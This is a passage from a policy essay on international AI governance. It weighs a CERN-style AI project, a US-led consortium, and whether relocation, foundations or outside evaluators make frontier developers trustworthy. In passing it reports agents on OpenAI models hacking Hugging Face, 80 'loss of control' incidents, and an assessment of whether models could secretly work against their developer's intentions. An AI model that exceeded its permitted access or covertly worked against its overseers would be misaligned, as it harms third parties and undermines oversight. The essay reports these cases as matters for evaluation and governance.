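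That is a fair defence of a research institute, but not of a body that could replace a frontier developer. The EU's actual plans are smaller still. The Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank behind the blueprint, regards RAISE, the EU's planned AI research council, as a possible start on the research part of the idea. *The European Commission is playing with words*, an opinion piece in Science|Business, argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of a real CERN for AI.

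#### The American-led project

Forethought gives the United States a majority because it thinks Washington would refuse anything less. The other founders' protection comes mainly from the rules for major decisions, such as releasing a model, publishing its weights or choosing the values it should follow. These rules need careful drafting. Only countries would vote, and companies could buy part of the 23% of equity reserved for later investors. If companies bought all of it and the remaining equity carried the votes, the American share would be:

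52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%

This is just over two thirds, so the United States could win every vote alone unless the treaty fixed its share at 52%. Without a fixed share, the only real check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders agree, which the voting clause in Forethought's draft treaty leaves out.

The technical safeguards have a similar gap. Splitting encrypted weights between countries protects a stored copy but not one in use, so a government that took over a running data centre might be able to copy the weights. The shutdown switches are meant to prevent this, but they would work only if the government could not disconnect them first. Forethought proposes splitting the weights only if this is technically feasible.

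Forethought argues that the United States would have reason to share control of technology its companies can already build, because partners would help pay for it, supply talent and secure the chip supply. Partners could also threaten to withhold essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines that make advanced chips, or to close their markets. These threats might matter if governments came to believe that one country was about to gain overwhelming power, but they are otherwise much less credible because most of the partners depend on the United States for their defence.

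#### A single body for frontier training

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would prevent anyone else from doing so. They would jointly support the consortium, keep it highly secure and share the benefits. Companies could still build narrower systems.

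Forethought's 2026 plan contains a milder version of this monopoly. Member countries would ban training any model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold for a frontier developer, unless the project approved and supervised it. Non-members that respected the limit would receive a share of the equity and cheap access to some models, while those that broke it would lose AI-related trade with members.

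"Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC): A Proposal for International Coordination on AI" does not address how to enforce the ban or make it politically possible. If the consortium included both the United States and China, neither would be likely to accept the other having a voting majority. The consortium would need inspectors who could find large collections of chips, and joint control of the only frontier weights. A computing-power threshold would also need regular revision, since better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power.

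The most troubling objection is that a monopoly would concentrate great power in one institution. If its leaders abused that power, or a thief obtained its model weights, no competing laboratory could respond. Supporters can reply that rivalry is also dangerous, because companies that fear losing a race may skip safety work. Forethought values the monopoly for this reason, since it could let the developer pause for a few months at a critical point. To limit abuse, Forethought relies on votes by several democracies, but the strength of this safeguard depends on whether those countries could stop the largest member.

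### What an existing company would need to join

A company could take part without selling itself or moving. Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, pay for much larger training runs and own the resulting models. Alternatively, under a structure copied from Urenco, the developer would keep its business while a committee of governments controlled access to the weights, the location of sensitive sites and any change of ownership.

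An American developer would first need the US government's consent, since foreign staff and inspectors would have access to its models. A formal treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, though the president and Congress can sometimes use a simpler agreement. A later president might still withdraw, as the United States did from the World Health Organization in January 2026. The treaty would have to specify who would keep the weights, chips and staff if this happened.

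A sale of the whole business would also need approval from the Foundation at OpenAI, and probably from both the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. Member states could hardly afford to buy out the shareholders, since the budget of the proposed CERN for AI would buy less than 3% of Anthropic at its offer price.

A training contract would avoid that cost but create others. If the project required Anthropic to stop its own frontier training, the company would lose its future models while still owing hundreds of billions of dollars for computing capacity. The project would have to take over much of that capacity or compensate the company for it. It would also need to match private developers' salaries, which public bodies often find difficult. Petropoulos and colleagues report that EuroHPC struggled to recruit specialists.

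Finally, the treaty would need to bind the states whose companies supply the laboratory. These states could promise not to use sanctions or export controls to interrupt its access to chips, cloud services, software or payments, except under agreed conditions and after a long notice period. The ICC took 20 months to rearrange its finances, so two years' notice would have been enough. The same notice would help an AI laboratory less, because nobody outside the existing supply chain could build a replacement for the most advanced chips in two years.

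## Whether relocation or neutrality makes a developer more trustworthy

People who want a developer to move abroad, or to put itself under a foundation or a treaty, often say that this would make it more trustworthy. The word can mean at least four things, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another:

- It can refuse an abusive demand from a government.
- It keeps its safety promises when they cost it money.
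- Outsiders can check what it does.
- Users in other countries keep their access to its models.

The table gives estimates of what three measures would add for an American developer. In an outside inspection, people who do not work for the developer examine its models, records and staff.

| | Parent and headquarters abroad | Controlling foundation | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing abusive demands | Little protection from the US, and new exposure to the host state | Directors who support executives after a costly refusal | Publicity, unless the demand is secret |
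| Keeping costly promises | Nothing in itself | A real check, if the foundation has a veto and uses it | Evidence of a breach, but no power to stop it |
| Letting outsiders check | Nothing in itself | A right of access that managers cannot withdraw | Direct evidence, within the agreed limits |
| Keeping foreign users' access | Little while weights, chips and cloud suppliers are American | Very little | Very little |

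### Refusing an abusive demand

In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms, but in June it obeyed a Commerce Department export order within hours. Anthropic could do without the Pentagon as a customer, whereas defying the export order would have been a crime. A headquarters in Dublin would not have changed its reasons in either case.

Refusals alone are also a poor measure of trustworthiness. People disagree about whether either demand was abusive, and a developer that ignored a sensible safety order would deserve less trust.

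Outside inspectors could make it harder for a developer to give in quietly to a government demand. For example, they might notice that it had trained a model to drop its usual limits for one agency. But they may not see the demand itself. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic's evaluators cannot see customer data or legally privileged information, and a secret government order could easily fall into one of those categories.

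### Keeping promises that cost money

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause training more powerful models if the company's safeguards fell behind. Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

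Neither Anthropic's legal home nor its Long-Term Benefit Trust changed. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust about changes, but the Trust could not veto them.

The main argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. This argument is serious, but it was just as true in 2023. A company makes such a pledge in advance to bind itself, because it expects to find good reasons for breaking the pledge later.

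In the same week, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, at a cost it later estimated at billions of dollars. It therefore kept one promise and abandoned another while based in the same country. One possible explanation is that losing the Pentagon as a customer reduced its revenue, while a long pause might have made it lose its place at the frontier.

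A foundation with a veto over the safety policy could have blocked the change, but California's SB 53 could not, because it lets a large developer make a material change to its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Outside reviewers can help by judging whether a company has reached the point where a promise takes effect. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of automating AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a comment quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, said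 that in her view Anthropic had already reached the "dramatic acceleration" of research that its policy describes.

METR can't make Anthropic act on that reading, but Anthropic does have to respond to it publicly. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised a report on the company's compliance with its policy.

Executives' statements are weaker evidence. In September Sam Altman said he would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety first at their expense (Kahn, 2026, *Push for AI regulation mounts*). Investors will learn whether he means it when a safety decision loses them money.

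### Letting outsiders check

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to have independent evaluators permanently on site at Anthropic and named METR as his preferred partner. Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Later that month several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that encouraged independent evaluation but did not specify how it should work.

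The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the results. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control, because they feared evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for evaluators to have broad access, protection from retaliation and independent control of their findings.

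#### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, although they cannot see the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

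Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the company's requirements for evaluators and says they should not own shares in the developer, but Anthropic still chooses them.

A separate project that began earlier in the year gave METR deep access to Anthropic. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

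McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reasoning is plausible, since rivals could use an account of what speeds up research. The public now has to rely on METR's judgement, which is better than relying only on a company that sells the models.

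#### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The limits in the table come mainly from Zvi's critical commentary, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months. To publish what employees tell them, they need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
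| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | Narrower than METR proposed, with a broader second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with no publication of results on models used only inside OpenAI |

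These investigations are useful, but they give the assessors much less access than employees have. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Zvi's most important objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

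In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a copy of CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Whatever the reason, the dismissals may also make other employees nervous about volunteering information to evaluators.

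Evaluators can be cautious too. METR and Redwood Research had earlier investigated a July incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reports that the evaluators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. They stood by their findings but admitted that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

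A controlling foundation could reduce this pressure by choosing and paying the evaluators itself and giving them a right of access that the company's managers could not cancel. The OpenAI Foundation has enough money to do so, although its shares give it a financial interest in favorable results.

Moving abroad would not make inspections easier or their results more convincing to a suspicious government, as Kaspersky found with its transparency centre in Zurich.

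#### Government tests and audits

Governments already test models from developers based in other countries. In late 2024, the British and American AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, under voluntary agreements. Anthropic's memorandum with Singapore provides for technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, according to Constantin.

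Voluntary cooperation can work better than a legal power that the developer resists. The EU's AI Office has struggled to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, although the company signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. But a developer can end a voluntary agreement when the results become embarrassing, while it could not simply decline the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Developers write their own safety frameworks, however, so even a strict auditor may confirm only that a company followed rules it had already relaxed.

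### Keeping access for foreign users

Neither a foreign parent company nor a foundation could have kept foreign users connected under the June order. A foundation could at most require the company to treat all countries equally where the law allowed it.

Foreign users would be safer if a copy of the model ran in their own country, on local chips and under a contract that a local court could enforce. An American order addressed to the developer might still end this arrangement, so important users would also need an alternative, such as an open-weight model they could run themselves.

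### The case for leaving

In the Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, Thomas Knapp argues that AI developers should leave the United States. He regards the June order as revenge for Anthropic's refusal to help with autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also thinks it violated the First Amendment, because courts have treated code as speech and AI models are code. Since he doesn't expect American governments to respect the Constitution, he wants developers to move their companies and operations to a country that will promise not to interfere, in return for investment and reasonable taxes.

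The government's handling of the June order lends some support to his argument, and a company that has been through this once has good reason to want a base in a second country.

The free-speech argument is less secure than Knapp suggests. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, the case he relies on, a Ninth Circuit panel held in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech. But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The argument is also weaker for model weights, because cryptographers can read each other's source code but a person can learn almost nothing by reading the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Courts also let governments regulate some protected speech.

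Knapp's practical advice could also weaken safety oversight. A small country that depends on a developer's taxes may keep its promise not to interfere, but it may also be reluctant to investigate a dangerous model. The developer would then be freer both to refuse abusive demands and to break its safety promises. Knapp's own example also weakens the case for leaving the United States. He recalls that campaigners defeated the encryption controls of the 1990s, and they did so largely through American courts and politics.

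### The case for staying

A developer that stays in the United States answers to a government that voters can replace and to courts that can enforce orders against the developer's staff and assets. Those courts can also restrain the government, as the California judgment against the Pentagon showed.

State officials can act against companies even when the federal government prefers not to. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. If OpenAI's staff and records were in Dublin, California could still sue over harm in the state, but would find it harder to question witnesses, obtain documents and make the company change how it works.

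The argument is weakest for people outside the United States. Foreign users could not vote against the government that cut them off in June. Americans get less federal oversight than the argument implies, since President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Ireland and Britain also have elections and independent courts. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid a host state that cannot or will not enforce its laws, but not to prefer the United States to every other democracy.

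### The case for spreading out

Leicht rejects a full relocation of American developers but wants a large minority of their computing, business and cooperation with governments to be in allied democracies. He still thinks the American project is the best available and sees capacity elsewhere as a backup if Washington overreaches.

He expects three benefits for the host countries. They could enforce contracts for access to the best models, because a developer that broke one would lose the use of its local data centre. They would gain tax revenue if AI replaced human workers. They could also drive up prices elsewhere, much as oil producers can, by threatening to switch off, say, 10% of the world's capacity for running models.

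Leicht suggests attracting developers with government contracts, investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds, quicker permits for power plants and data centres, and lower corporate taxes. He also wants copyright and data rules at least as liberal as American ones, so that developers would train models in allied countries rather than just open offices there. Canada and Europe could start the project and share the costs and revenue.

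He warns against courting a developer in public. Washington knows that the company can't really leave, so an offer gives the company no bargaining power. The company may also have to reject the offer loudly to avoid looking disloyal, which would make quieter cooperation harder. He would present the plan to the American government as foreign investment in American companies, and let that government limit technology transfer.

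Sadiq Khan and Alexander Pröll both ignored this advice, and no public evidence shows that their letters harmed Anthropic. The advice is sensible but untested, and it is hard to follow because a democracy can't change its copyright law or invest its pension funds in secret.

The plan's larger problem is that it improves foreign users' access by giving more governments power over the developer. Leicht replies that any host can switch off a data centre, so having several is safer. That holds for computing capacity, since losing one site in ten is better than losing the only one. But more sites put model weights at greater risk, because each site with a copy gives another government the chance to seize them and thieves another place to steal them.

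### Threats to leave

Developers can also use the possibility of leaving as leverage. In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act, but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He objected to a draft that might have classed systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after the London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

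The final law did not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk, but so many companies and governments had lobbied over it that Altman's influence is impossible to isolate. He was also threatening to stop selling in Europe, not to relocate his company, which was already American. A threat to withdraw is easier to believe than a threat to relocate, because a company can withdraw a product in a day and bring it back later.

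In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if political opposition blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. The following month Altman said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Bonta later presented the company's promise to stay as a gain, so the possibility of departure seems to have had some value in the negotiations.

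A developer's threat to relocate is much more credible against California than against the United States, because the developer could move its headquarters to Texas without exporting anything or acquiring a foreign parent company.

### Whether developers look for lighter rules

Companies often warn governments that strict rules will drive AI development elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites OpenAI's warning about "regulatory arbitrage" (choosing a location for its lighter rules) and treats it as part of a mistaken belief that safety oversight must slow development. Lancieri's *AI regulation* analyses how countries and companies can use regulation strategically in international competition. Such work explains why a developer might move for lighter rules, but it does not measure how many do.

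The available figures on relocation mostly concern companies much smaller than frontier AI developers. About 10% of the EU's fast-growing young companies move abroad, around 85% of them to the United States, according to the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025), which draws on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. Many EU companies that consider moving to the United States expect better access to markets and investment there. Technology rules are also lighter there, so the totals alone can't separate companies seeking markets and investment from those seeking lighter regulation.

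ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of founders had either moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The same article cites European Commission research that puts the actual relocation rate at 3.3% to 4.3% for start-ups with venture capital, ten times the rate for comparable companies without it. Both groups face much the same rules, so the gap suggests that investors strongly influence who moves.

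There is better evidence that developers withhold products. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research institute GovAI, lists 68 cases in which companies released AI products late or not at all in those markets. It tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56. Most of the regulatory problems came from data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused delays, although its data covered only ten months under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

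Some businesses can relocate much more easily than frontier AI developers. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new digital tokens shifted to Europe after American regulators took a tougher line in July 2017. The organisers of these sales could sell worldwide from almost anywhere, so moving may have cost them little. Moving would be far more expensive for a frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. Such a developer can respond to an unwelcome rule more cheaply by delaying a product or lobbying.

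The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty* observes that Austria's proposal to Anthropic presented legal predictability as a reason to move there, although people had long expected European rules to drive AI companies away.
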